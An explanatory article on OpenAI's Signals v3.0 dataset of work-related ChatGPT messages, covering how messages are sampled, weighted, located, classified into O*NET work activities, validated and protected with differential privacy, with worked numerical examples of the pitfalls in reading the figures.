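# OpenAI's Signals data on how people use ChatGPT for work

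## What OpenAI Signals is and what was released in October 2026

OpenAI Signals is a public programme of statistics and reports on how people use the products of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 26 October 2026, the company's Economic Research team released version 3.0 of the Signals dataset. This version adds data that sort work-related ChatGPT messages into 165 work activities, covering nearly 100 countries and the seven quarters from January 2025 to September 2026. Signals counts each prompt a user sends as one message. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), the post that announced the release, gives examples of the activities, from preparing instructional materials to programming and analysing business data.

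OpenAI offers the figures mainly for other people's research, and suggests that researchers compare countries, follow changes over time and match the data to other economic indicators. Studying employment requires such matching, because the files contain shares of messages and some rankings, but no wages, job counts or output. The post ends by inviting research into what the patterns mean for workers and businesses, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* for the marketing news site PPC Land.

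The dataset is cited separately as Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*. Its nine authors are Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David J. Deming, Zoe Hitzig, Drew Johnston, Alex Martin Richmond, Christopher Ong, Carl Yan Shan and Kevin Wadman.

### What is in the download

Version 3.0 consists of 24 spreadsheets. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all of them and found that the October post uses only the file on work activities. The other 23 cover topics, countries, US states, age groups, subscription plans, work and non-work use, and whether users have typically masculine or feminine first names. OpenAI also has a web page with charts of the individual data, but the monthly shares for work activities are available only in the downloadable files.

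OpenAI released the data under a Creative Commons CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone use, share and adapt it if they credit the source. The spreadsheets come with a README, which OpenAI also calls the data dictionary. It defines the columns, describes the privacy method and gives the full instructions for the classifiers, the language models that put each message into a category.

The figures reflect only individual ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which people generally manage for themselves, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). OpenAI has a separate dataset for organisations, Enterprise Signals, which it describes as tracking AI adoption across industries and business functions. The article *OpenAI B2B Signals Shows Enterprise AI Needs More Than Access* describes B2B Signals, a recurring report on company use, as a study of how businesses move from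 having AI tools to building them into their workflows.

Because of this split, the October data cover only some of the work people do with ChatGPT. They include an accountant who pastes a client letter into a personal Plus account, but not a colleague who does the same through the firm's enterprise account. OpenAI warns that the individual data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

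### From a single paper to a regular series

Signals grew out of a research paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI announced the paper on 15 September 2025 in *How people are using ChatGPT*, calling it the largest study to date of consumer use. The paper drew on 1.5 million conversations and was released through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation that circulates economists' working papers. It followed the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Seven of the nine people who sign version 3.0 also wrote that paper; Johnston and Richmond are the additions. Signals uses the paper's classifier instructions, and in both, software sorts the messages so that no researcher has to read them.

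A single paper can only describe ChatGPT use over a limited period, and the product changes every few months. In February 2026 OpenAI turned this research into a continuing series with an openly political purpose. In the launch report, published by its global affairs side, the company argued that governments, employers and schools were making decisions about AI with little to go on besides "speculation and anecdotes". OpenAI (2026) offered Signals as a complement to official statistics, updated quarterly, to support workforce decisions and economic policy, among other uses. The intended readers include workers choosing which skills to learn, educators redesigning courses, journalists, and officials deciding where to direct public investment.

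In its launch report, OpenAI tells policymakers that if usage patterns suggest that AI is augmenting workers more than replacing them, attention should shift towards productivity, mobility and the quality of work. Message counts are weak evidence of which is happening. A request to draft a supplier contract looks the same whether it saves a lawyer an hour or means that a small firm no longer hires one. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in which answer policymakers hear. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to consider them separately from the company's commentary.

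The first version had 16 files covering July 2024 to December 2025. Its only country data was a ranking by messages per person, and it broke down work activities only for the United States. Reports followed, ten of them between May and September 2026 by Rijo's count, including one in July on how AI is expanding what people do at work.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) presented the company's first country-by-country data on how people use ChatGPT, as opposed to how much. It covered topics, age groups and the difference between asking for information and asking ChatGPT to produce something. The ranking by messages per person covered 144 countries, the figures on images and other media 126, and the age trends 111. The October work-activity file, which divides the messages more finely, covers nearly 100 countries, only 74 of which appear in all seven quarters.

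For version 3.0, OpenAI also drew a larger sample and restated the earlier months, so the new series does not line up exactly with the old one (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). A trend that runs from a number in the February files to one in the October files mixes real change with a change of method. The restated series avoids this problem because it goes back to July 2024 for most measures.

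### O*NET, the source of the categories

The 165 work activities come from O*NET, an occupational database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET describes hundreds of occupations by what people in them do, and it arranges those descriptions in levels, from general activities that almost every job involves to tasks that belong to a single occupation.

At the top are 41 broad work activities, officially "Generalized Work Activities". Below them come 332 Intermediate Work Activities, or IWAs, the level that Signals uses. Each IWA divides into detailed work activities, of which there are about two thousand, and these in turn connect to the task lists of particular occupations. Here is one strand, from top to bottom:

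| Level | Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad work activity | 4.A.2.b.1 | Making decisions and solving problems |
| Intermediate Work Activity (IWA) | 4.A.2.b.1.I07 | Edit written materials or documents |
| Detailed work activity | the IWA's code plus a D-number | Edit written materials |
| Task | separate numbering for each occupation | For editors: rewriting and editing copy so that it reads better |

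The codes go from general to specific. In 4.A.2.b.1.I07, 4.A stands for work activities in general, 4.A.2 for mental processes, 4.A.2.b for reasoning and decision making, and 4.A.2.b.1 for the broad activity "Making decisions and solving problems". I07 is the seventh IWA within that activity. Deleting the last part of an IWA's code gives the code of its broad activity. The classifier assigns each message at most one IWA, so adding the shares of all the IWAs whose codes begin with 4.A.2.b.1 gives the share of the broad activity without counting any message twice.

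The IWA list in the README that OpenAI published in February has eleven entries under "Making decisions and solving problems". Some fit the name, such as making legal decisions or diagnosing health conditions, but the list also includes editing documents and altering audio or video recordings. Asking ChatGPT to tidy up a memo therefore counts towards the total for decision-making. Rijo's headline that Americans use ChatGPT at work most "to make decisions" is faithful to O*NET's label, but readers who take the label in its everyday sense will misunderstand what the category contains.

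O*NET splits writing across several activities. It puts editing under decisions, developing marketing materials under "Thinking creatively" (4.A.2.b.2), and preparing informational or instructional materials under the broad activity for documenting and recording information (4.A.3.b.6). The topic files in Signals use OpenAI's own categories, which include a "Writing" heading. Because the two systems group tasks differently, a figure for writing from one cannot be used to check a figure from the other.

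The main reason to use O*NET is that other researchers already do. Government statistics count workers by occupation, and O*NET links occupations to activities, so researchers can use it to connect ChatGPT messages to jobs. Other studies of AI use do the same. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, also centres on IWAs, though it considers them both as goals of the user and as actions of the AI. The middle level is also a reasonable compromise, because the broad activities hide too much detail, as the editing example shows, and two thousand detailed ones would leave very few messages in each.

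About half of the 332 IWAs have no figure of their own in the October release. Many describe physical work that people seldom bring to a chatbot, such as "Climb equipment or structures" or "Embalm corpses". In the February files, OpenAI grouped the rare IWAs under "Other IWA", partly to protect privacy.

### How to read a row

Each row in a Signals spreadsheet contains a period, the values of some grouping columns, and a number. In most files that number is a share of messages between 0 and 1, so 0.423 means 42.3%. The README defines each file in conditional probability notation. For example, P(topic | month) means the share of messages on each topic within a given month. The file takes the group of messages defined after the vertical bar as 100% and divides it by whatever comes before the bar.

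To see why the order matters, suppose one month's sample has 1,000 messages. Of these, 300 are work-related, 200 are about writing, and 120 are both.

| Definition | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(writing \| month) | What share of all messages is about writing? | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| P(writing \| month, work-related) | What share of work-related messages is about writing? | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% |
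| P(work-related \| month, writing) | What share of writing messages is work-related? | 120 ÷ 200 = 60% |

All three numbers are correct, but a careless headline writer could call any of them the share of ChatGPT use that is "writing for work". The actual share is a fourth number, 12% of messages. The spreadsheets behind the second and third rows of the table were also easy to confuse, because their names in the first version differed only in the order of the words "topic" and "work_related".

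The relevant measure for work activities is P(activity | month, work-related), the share of a month's work-related messages that are about a given activity. In the February files, a row with the month 2025-06-01, the code 4.A.2.b.1.I07 and the value 0.120 would mean that 12% of work-related US messages in June 2025 were about editing documents. A sister file, P(activity | month), used all US messages as its base, so the same activity would usually have a different share there. The October release adds countries and quarters, so each share is a percentage of one country's work-related messages in one quarter. Rijo's figure of 21.6% for decisions and problem-solving in the United States in early 2026 uses this base.

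The spreadsheet gives shares of messages, not the number of messages. If a country's work-related messages double from 100 million to 200 million while the share for editing falls from 12% to 9%, the number of editing messages rises from 12 million to 18 million, but the spreadsheet shows only the fall in share. Similarly, a higher percentage in Germany than in the United States would not mean that Germans send more messages of that kind, in total or per person. The separate ranking files do compare use per person, but they only rank countries or states, with 1 for the highest, and don't show how far apart they are.

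Shares within a group may not add up to exactly 1, mainly because of rounding to three decimal places, according to OpenAI. A language model inferred the categories from the text of the conversations, and nobody asked users what they were doing or what their jobs were. A row for "Prepare legal or regulatory documents" may therefore include messages from both lawyers and a landlord writing a lease.

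## Which messages are counted

OpenAI bases version 3.0 on one million ChatGPT messages for each month from July 2024 to September 2026, or 27 million in all. The work-activity file starts in January 2025, so it covers 21 of the 27 months. According to the README for this version, which Rijo quotes, the sample includes only accounts "with an associated declared age of at least 18". All are individual accounts.

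OpenAI described the selection more fully in February 2026, for version 1.0. According to its *Download data and methodology*, the company starts with an internal table that already holds only a sample of messages. It then draws from this table so that every eligible message has the same chance of selection. An internal tool removes personal information from the text and separates the message from the user's account, and a classifier categorizes it.

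A global percentage needs far fewer than a million messages a month, but a sample that large helps when researchers divide it by country and activity. If a country sends 0.5% of all messages, it contributes about 15,000 of the three million messages sampled in a quarter, and perhaps 5,000 of those are work-related. An activity with a true share of 3% would then account for around 150 messages, and chance alone would usually put its measured share between 2.5% and 3.5%. Version 1.0 sampled 100,000 messages a month, which would leave 15 messages for the same activity and widen the range to between 1.5% and 4.5%. The noise that OpenAI adds for privacy widens both ranges.

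### Weights for each day

The fraction of messages that OpenAI logs in its internal table has varied over time. A simple count would therefore give too much influence to days when OpenAI logged a larger fraction. To correct this, OpenAI gives each message a weight that depends on its date:

weight for a day = the day's share of all messages that month ÷ the day's share of the sample

In an invented month with only two days, people send 60% of their messages on Monday and 40% on Sunday, but the sample contains equal numbers from each. Monday's messages get a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2, and Sunday's get 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. If 40% of Monday's messages and 20% of Sunday's are work-related, the unweighted sample gives a work share of 30%, while the weighted sample gives the correct share of 32%.

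In the README for version 1.0, OpenAI calls the overall effect of the weights minor and gives their upper limit as 1.5. A day with a weight of 1.5 makes up two-thirds of the share of the sample that it should. The limit dates from February 2026 and applies to the smaller sample used then.

These weights correct only for dates, whereas the weights in a labour force survey are meant to make the sample resemble a country's workforce by age, occupation or income. People who send many messages count for more than people who send few.

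### How OpenAI assigns a country

OpenAI infers location from the IP address, the network address that comes with each request. In its February method page, OpenAI says these locations are approximate and warns of errors with mobile networks, proxies and VPNs (services that route a connection through another computer, often abroad). Each message counts toward the country it appears to come from, so a German consultant who spends a week in Madrid adds to Spain's figures for that week.

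Some of these errors probably affect work more than personal use. Many companies send their employees' internet traffic through a VPN, so someone in Warsaw who opens a personal ChatGPT account on a work laptop may be counted in the country where the employer keeps its servers. VPN users in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT are also counted in another country's figures. These messages hardly affect the figures for a large country, but they could change the mix of activities in a small one that hosts many servers.

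### What OpenAI leaves out

Enterprise accounts are probably the largest omission for the study of work, and OpenAI expects the data to understate business use. OpenAI's May 2026 update, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, also lists the company's education products among the exclusions, so the figures leave out teachers who prepare lessons on a school's account.

Leaving out company accounts changes the mix of work counted as well as the amount, because the sample then leans towards freelancers, small firms and employees whose employers provide no ChatGPT account. It can also create a false trend. For example, an employee might send 60 messages a month from a Plus account, half of them for work. If the employer then buys enterprise accounts and the 30 work messages move there, the work share of the Plus account falls from 50% to zero, although the employee uses ChatGPT for work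 as much as before. This could explain some of the recorded fall in the work share, and the effect would be larger in countries where companies buy more enterprise accounts.

The sample also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This lowers the measured share of programming and other technical work, and the effect increases as Codex use grows. The Next Web, citing an OpenAI paper, reported that active Codex users increased fivefold in the first half of 2026, while requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold. In its May update, OpenAI said that Codex was probably drawing technical work towards coding agents.

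Even so, Codex is unlikely to account for most of the decline in technical messages. By Rijo's count, programming, maths and data analysis together fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. Chatterji and colleagues found a drop from nearly 12% to about 5% in the year to July 2025, well before Codex's growth in 2026. Programmers may have moved to other companies' tools by then, or new users with other interests may have made technical messages a smaller share of the total.

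OpenAI also removes users who have opted out of having their data used for training. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, points out that training is the default on Free and Plus accounts, so the users removed are those who changed the setting. Lawyers, therapists and developers who handle a company's private code have more reason than most to do so. Their absence probably lowers the work share, and activities that involve confidential material may be especially undercounted. The size of these effects depends on how many people opt out, which the Signals files do not give.

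By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, the interface for software developers, though customers can choose to share it. A sample limited to messages available for training would therefore miss most company use, even without a separate rule excluding enterprise messages.

The effect of removing deleted accounts is harder to predict. In version 1.0, OpenAI also removed deleted conversations and the messages of deactivated or banned users. People may delete work chats, such as one containing a client's financial records, or personal chats, such as one about a divorce, and these deletions shift the work share in opposite directions. The removals could also affect trends. If OpenAI applies the rule each time it draws a sample, someone who used ChatGPT in 2024 and deleted the account in 2026 would disappear from the 2024 figures, and the early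 months would overrepresent people who kept their accounts.

The age limit probably raises the work share, because teenagers use ChatGPT more for homework than for paid work. The limit is based on the age users declare, and OpenAI has described it in two ways. The README requires a declared age of at least 18, while the February method page says that users who report being younger are removed. A user who never gave an age would be excluded under the README's rule but included under the method page's.

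### Messages, conversations and users

Signals samples messages directly. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 paper behind Signals, instead took a random sample of conversations and then picked one message from each. OpenAI notes that some shares differ as a result.

An invented group of ten users shows why. One heavy user sends 55 messages, all for work. Nine light users send five messages each, all personal, and each has a single conversation. The group sends 100 messages in total. The work share depends on what the researcher samples and on how the heavy user divides up the messages:

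| Sampling unit | Heavy user has one conversation of 55 messages | Heavy user has 11 conversations of five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 55 of 100 = 55% | 55 of 100 = 55% |
| Conversations | 1 of 10 = 10% | 11 of 20 = 55% |
| Users | 1 of 10 = 10% | 1 of 10 = 10% |

Sampling messages and sampling conversations give different results when one kind of conversation tends to be longer than another. Neither method measures the share of people who use ChatGPT for work, which is 10% in this group throughout.

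Real users differ at least as much as the invented ones. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a separate study from the paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, draws on the full ChatGPT histories of paid participants. The middle half of them had between 15 and 193 conversations each. The participants were volunteers from an online work platform and do not represent their countries, and some of the difference may reflect how far back their histories go. Still, a nearly thirteenfold difference within the middle half suggests that heavy users strongly influence any count of messages.

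OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026), which follows a 0.1% sample of recently created accounts, found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Message shares therefore give established users more weight than newcomers. The report also gives percentages of active users, for instance by language or type of first name, which are not comparable with the message shares in the Signals files.

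A task that takes many messages is also counted many times. A programmer who reports the same error to ChatGPT twelve times adds twelve messages to the programming total, while a manager who gets a usable letter on the first attempt adds one to the writing total. A high share can mean that people bring an activity to ChatGPT often, or that the activity takes a lot of back-and-forth.

### Why figures from different versions do not join up

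OpenAI has enlarged the monthly sample from 100,000 messages in version 1.0 to 300,000 and then, in version 3.0, to one million. Because of the restatement that came with the last increase, a single month can have different published values depending on the version. The 2025 paper adds another set of figures for some of the same months. The share of messages unrelated to work, for which Rijo gives both the paper's figures and the new ones, shows how large the differences can be:

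| Source | First figure | Last figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 53% (June 2024) | over 70% (June 2025) |
| Signals version 3.0 | 48.4% (July 2024) | 67.8% (September 2026) |

Non-work use rises in both series, but combining figures from the two distorts the trend. Between the paper's figure for June 2025 and the version 3.0 figure for September 2026, non-work use appears to fall from over 70% to 67.8%, which could be mistaken for a shift back towards work. Between the version 3.0 figure for July 2024 (48.4%) and the paper's figure for June 2025, it appears to rise by more than 21 points in eleven months. The paper's own figures show a smaller rise of somewhat more than 17 points over the full year.

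The new series begins 4.6 points lower, and most of that gap must come from differences in method. The one-month difference in starting dates can't explain it, because non-work use was growing and July should have been slightly higher than June. Chance is also a poor explanation, because even with a sample of 100,000 messages, the estimate of a share near 50% would rarely be off by more than 0.3 points. The switch from counting conversations to counting messages would lower the non-work share if work conversations tend to be longer, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to separate this effect from other changes.

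*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026), an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, reported that looking things up now accounts for about as many messages as writing does, but has risen less than in earlier data.

The restated series avoids these breaks, but it can be unclear which figures an older study used. OpenAI originally asked people who used the Signals files to cite the 2025 paper, so a study from early 2026 that cites only that paper may contain either the paper's own figures or those of version 1.0. OpenAI's current citation, to Chatterji and colleagues, names version 3.0 and includes the date of access.

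## How a message is assigned to a work activity

Suppose a shop manager pastes a colleague's complaint into ChatGPT and types "rewrite this HR complaint". Before OpenAI can count this message in its work-activity file, a language model classifies the text under two separate sets of instructions, one for whether the message is part of someone's work and one for which activity it involves. The model assigns activities even to messages unrelated to a job, but the figures for work-related use include only those it also classified as work.

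The model also gives each message one of 24 topic labels and classifies it as asking for information, asking ChatGPT to do something, or expressing a view. OpenAI uses these labels in other files.

### What the model receives

In the method OpenAI described in February 2026, personal details and account information are removed from a message before the classifier processes it. The classifier therefore has no information about the user's job or employer beyond what remains in the conversation.

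OpenAI then adds up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a follow-up such as "make it shorter" means little without them. Using the whole conversation could mislead the model, since some people keep a single conversation going indefinitely and switch between subjects. But the limit can also leave out context the model needs. If the manager returns to the complaint after many messages about holiday plans, the original request may no longer be among the ten.

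OpenAI cuts each message to 5,000 characters, a little over 800 English words, to reduce the variation that very long inputs cause. It doesn't specify which end it cuts. If it keeps the beginning, a message containing a long contract followed by "translate this into Spanish" loses the request, and the model may classify the message under legal documents.

In February the classifier was gpt-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. OpenAI's download page for version 3.0 doesn't name the model and refers readers to the data dictionary for the method. Two models given the same instructions can label borderline messages differently, so a change of model would be another reason not to combine figures from different versions.

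### Deciding whether a message is work

OpenAI has the model label the user's last message 1 if it seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment" and 0 if it does not. OpenAI gives the model one example of each. "Rewrite this HR complaint" is likely to be work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" is not. OpenAI also tells the model not to carry out any instructions in the conversation, which should stop it from rewriting the complaint instead of labeling it.

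Both examples are easy to classify. A cover letter for a job application and an apology to a boss are harder. OpenAI's instructions for topics list both under personal writing, but that doesn't determine whether they count as work. The work instructions contain no rule for people who are looking for a job or dealing with their employer on a private matter. The model can't answer "unsure", so it has to label every borderline message as work or not work.

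The classifier also has to infer from a message's wording whether it is for work. A plumber at work and a homeowner can use the same words to ask why a tap still drips after a new washer. A request to tighten the summary of a quarterly report is much easier to recognise as work. The classifier probably misses more work by plumbers, cooks and carers than by office staff, which would overstate office work's share of ChatGPT use at work.

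Students cause the opposite problem, because their coursework can look like paid work. One of OpenAI's sample messages asks for a discounted cash flow analysis (a way of valuing a company by its expected future income) of a company "we're looking to acquire". A banker could have written it, or a finance student copying out a case study. "Doing some work" could also describe homework, and OpenAI gives no example to rule that out. A critique on the website The Thoughtful Technologist similarly points out that some people learn Python for a new career and others out of curiosity, but the classifier allows only work or non-work.

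A separate school category would help with part of this problem, but OpenAI's page of charts, updated on the day of the October release, still divides use only into work and non-work. Non-work use on that page therefore includes any coursework that the model did not misclassify as work.

Adding a school category would also change the work share. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 messages, 300 come from paid work and 150 from university courses. If the model labels all the paid work correctly but also labels 30 of the coursework messages as work, the measured work share is 33%. With a school category, the model should label most of those 30 messages as school, and the work share would drop towards 30% even if people used ChatGPT in the same way. OpenAI would need to relabel the earlier months so that the new category didn't create an apparent fall in work use.

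### Choosing one activity out of 332

For the activity, OpenAI gives the model the codes and names of all 332 IWAs, the middle level of O*NET, but no definitions. The model has to choose the one that best matches what the user is trying to accomplish and explain its choice in a sentence. If the messages are unclear or ambiguous, it can return −1 instead. OpenAI illustrates the task with five messages:

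| User's message | Activity that OpenAI assigns | O*NET's broad activity |
|---|---|---|
| How do Python and JavaScript differ, and which is better for a beginner? | Evaluate the characteristics, usefulness, or performance of products or technologies | Judging the qualities of objects, services, or people |
| A greeting and a question about the weather | −1 (no activity) | None |
| Fix an error from a database | Program computer systems or production equipment | Interacting with computers |
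| The causes of the French Revolution | Research historical or social issues | Getting information |
| A discounted cash flow analysis for an acquisition | Calculate financial data | Estimating the quantifiable characteristics of products, events, or information |

The question about Python and JavaScript goes under evaluating technologies because the user is comparing two languages and hasn't asked for code. Under OpenAI's topic instructions, the same question would probably count as computer programming, a category that includes discussing programming languages. A researcher measuring how much people use ChatGPT for programming will get different answers from the two files, even if the model follows both sets of instructions perfectly.

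In the database example, the user pastes an error from a program that tried to store an email address that was already in the database. OpenAI files the message under programming, although "Resolve computer problems" would also fit. Both belong to "Interacting with computers", so choosing between them doesn't change that broad activity's total. "Diagnose system or equipment problems" is also a reasonable description, but O*NET puts it under "Making decisions and solving problems". A small difference in how the model interprets a message can therefore change its broad activity.

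Advertising copy could fit even more categories. "Develop marketing or promotional materials" comes under thinking creatively, "Write material for artistic or commercial purposes" under documenting information, and "Promote products, services, or programs" under selling or influencing others. OpenAI has no written rule for choosing among them. Its topic instructions are much more detailed, with about five sample messages for each of 22 topics, including some messages in French or Spanish. The work activity instructions have only five samples, all in English, which illustrate four of the 332 categories.

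The two sets of instructions also differ in how they treat earlier messages. For the work question, OpenAI tells the model to judge the last message. The activity instructions refer to a series of user messages and never single out the last one. Someone might ask several questions about dinner and then write "shorten this email to my client". The model should label that message as work because of the email, but it could still choose "Develop recipes or menus" as the activity because of the earlier questions. The message would then appear in the data as recipe development for work.

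#### Messages that involve several tasks

Because each message gets one activity at most, some of the work in a longer request goes unrecorded. A buyer might ask ChatGPT to summarise a supplier's contract, check the payment terms against a budget and draft an email asking for a discount. Signals can record three activities if the buyer sends these requests separately, but only one if they are all in the same message.

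Chin and Richmond (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study of work-related messages from US users in eight occupation groups. They treat the label as the message's main activity, not as a full account of its tasks. The problem could grow if people learn to give ChatGPT whole projects in a single message. An activity that is usually part of a larger job, such as checking figures, might then appear to decline even if people use ChatGPT for it as much as before.

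Chin and Richmond's method also lets the model partly correct its first choice. After assigning an IWA, the model selects a more detailed activity from within that IWA or from the five IWAs with the most similar names. A message first assigned to a neighbouring category can still get a suitable description. Signals publishes shares of IWAs, so its figures depend on the first choice.

Even a correct label may reveal little about someone's job. In Chin and Richmond's sample, 61.5% of messages involved generic activities that many occupations share, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities, so some of these labels may be too general.

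#### Who is doing the activity

OpenAI assigns a message to a work activity only if there is "direct evidence that the user is themself trying to accomplish" it. This rule is especially important for O*NET's advice categories, which cover giving advice to others. A financial adviser's question about how to explain pension options to a client fits "Advise others on financial matters". An employee's question about which pension option to choose does not, because the employee is receiving the advice.

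Rijo describes the growth of advice in the October data as more requests about "getting advice", but under OpenAI's rule, the O*NET categories for advising should contain messages from people preparing advice for someone else. The model may not always distinguish the two, since ChatGPT gives advice in both cases and none of OpenAI's five examples covers the difference. The shares alone don't show how many messages of each kind the categories contain. *Working with AI*, the study of Bing Copilot, avoided some of this confusion by classifying the user's goal and the AI's action separately.

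#### American categories in other countries

O*NET describes jobs in the United States, but the October release applies its activities to nearly 100 countries. Many of these activities, such as editing a document, are much the same across countries. Others depend on how a country organises its professions. A German notary, for example, is an independent public official who drafts property contracts and advises both parties, whereas most American notaries mainly witness signatures. The German notary's messages might fall under preparing legal documents, advising on legal matters or legal administration, and O*NET has no description of the German job to help choose between them.

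Deciding whether a message is about work may cause more trouble than the activity names. OpenAI's only example of work comes from an office with a human resources department. Someone who asks how much to charge for tomatoes at tomorrow's market is working, but might grow them on a family plot and have no employer or registered business. If the model is less likely to recognise this as work, more work will go uncounted in countries where many people earn their living informally. The messages that are counted would then overrepresent offices, and the mix of activities could look more similar across countries than it is.

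### How 332 activities become 165

The model chooses from all 332 activities, and OpenAI shortens the list only after the model has labelled the messages. In the October release, 167 activities have no separate figure. OpenAI's February README gives privacy and "robustness" as reasons for grouping rare activities under "Other IWA".

Counts for rare activities are less reliable because even a small error rate can add more wrong messages than correct ones. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 work messages are about repairing vehicle parts. The model finds 80 of these but also puts one in every thousand other messages into the category, which adds about 100 mistakes. The published count would be 180, and more than half of those messages would be misclassified. For an activity with 10,000 messages, the same error rates would give 8,000 correct labels and only 90 wrongly added messages.

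"Other IWA" can contain physical tasks such as drilling holes alongside rare office tasks such as drafting legislation, so a change in its share is hard to interpret. The group also has no O*NET code, so adding up the published activities within a broad activity gives only a minimum, which leaves out any rare ones that OpenAI has moved to "Other IWA". For instance, if few people ask ChatGPT about authorising business transactions, those messages could be missing from the total for "Making decisions and solving problems".

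The February README gives no threshold for rarity. If OpenAI applies one worldwide cut-off, an activity that is important in a few small countries could disappear from their figures because it is rare overall. A separate cut-off for each country would keep more local detail, but "Other IWA" would then cover different activities in different countries.

The README also doesn't explain how OpenAI handles messages that the model marks −1. These include messages that are too vague to classify and clear ones that involve no listed activity, like the question about the weather. OpenAI could put them in "Other IWA" or exclude them before calculating the shares. If 100 of 1,000 work messages are marked −1 and 90 others are about editing, editing's share is 9% with the −1 messages included and 10% without them.

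### How well the labels match human judgement

OpenAI's researchers don't read users' messages, so they tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with a third-party chatbot that users agreed to share for research. According to OpenAI, people labeled a sample of these conversations, and the researchers compared those labels with the model's. The 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues, from which Signals takes its instructions, used 149 conversations for this test.

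The Harvard Gazette (2025), the news site of the university where Deming works, reported that the technology categorised WildChat messages accurately. But when human judges categorised messages by topic, their agreement with one another was only 0.46, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. When people disagree this often, there is no firm set of correct answers for the model to match. Choosing a work activity is probably harder than choosing a topic, because many of the 332 names overlap.

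A sample of 149 conversations is large enough to detect serious problems with a yes-or-no question, but too small to measure accuracy precisely. If the model agreed with people in 85% of the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 91%. For work activities, the sample has fewer than one conversation for every two categories. Most categories could go untested, and an average score would not show which ones the model gets wrong most often.

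Relatively few of the 149 conversations were probably about work. According to Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, Washington Post journalists sorted 458 WildChat queries and found that 15% were about work or business, 18% were homework help and 7% were coding. If the test sample had the same mix, it contained about 22 conversations about work or business and 27 about homework, which is very little evidence on whether the model can tell a student's report from an employee's.

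WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's. They chose to use a free research service, and many had technical skills. The data-donation study from section two, *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, estimates that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven compared with a broader sample. A model that does well on programming questions would therefore score better on WildChat than on ordinary ChatGPT use. The dataset's paper dates from 2024, so the test can't include uses of ChatGPT that began later. An overall score from 149 conversations also can't establish whether the model labels Hindi or Portuguese as accurately as English.

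Some mistakes cancel out when OpenAI adds up the labels. If the model puts 50 editing messages under marketing and 50 marketing messages under editing, both totals are still correct. Mistakes that mostly go in one direction distort the totals. For the work question, the effect is:

measured work share = (share of work messages labelled as work × true work share) + (share of other messages labelled as work × true non-work share)

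Suppose the model recognises 90% of work messages and mistakes 10% of other messages for work. If the true work share falls from 50% to 30%, the measured share falls from 50% to 34%. The measured trend has the right direction, but the drop is 16 points instead of 20. Comparisons between countries are more easily distorted, because the error rates may differ with language and kind of work. If two countries both have a true work share of 30%, but the model mistakes 5% of other messages for work in one and 15% in the other, the measured shares are 30.5% and 37.5%, a seven-point gap caused entirely by the model's errors.

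Outside researchers can't check the classifier's accuracy on the original messages, because OpenAI releases only the totals, but they can test its instructions, which OpenAI has published in full. A team could run the instructions on conversations donated by people in several countries, ask the donors which messages were for work, and have local speakers assign the work activities. Comparing the results would give an error rate for each language and show how often the classifier wrongly labels students' messages as work.

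## How privacy protection changes the published figures

After the classifier labels the messages, OpenAI counts them, adds random noise to the counts and turns the noisy counts into percentages. It also leaves out figures based on too few messages.

Exact figures can reveal information about individual users. Suppose OpenAI reported that 141 sampled messages from Luxembourg were about preparing legal documents, and later corrected this to 140 because one user had deleted an account. Anyone who knew about the deletion would learn that this person had asked ChatGPT for help with legal documents. If both counts contain random noise, a difference of one reveals almost nothing about that person, because the noise alone could have caused it.

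### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect published results. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and for any set of possible results E:

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

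In Signals, a record is one message. M is the whole process that produces the published statistics, including the random noise, so the same messages can give slightly different results. The definition compares the probability of a result with and without a particular message in the dataset. Apart from the small allowance δ, one probability can be at most e^ε times the other, which is about 7.4 times for ε = 2 and 2.7 times for ε = 1.

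Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee asked ChatGPT to draft a resignation letter. With ε = 2, the published data could raise the manager's confidence to at most 88%, and with ε = 1, to at most 73%. If the manager starts at 1%, the limits are 6.9% and 2.7%. These are worst cases, in which the manager already knows every other message in the data.

The allowance δ covers rare results for which the limit can fail. In the README for version 1.0, OpenAI sets ε at 2 and δ at 1/N, where N is the number of messages in the period.

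### From a count to a share

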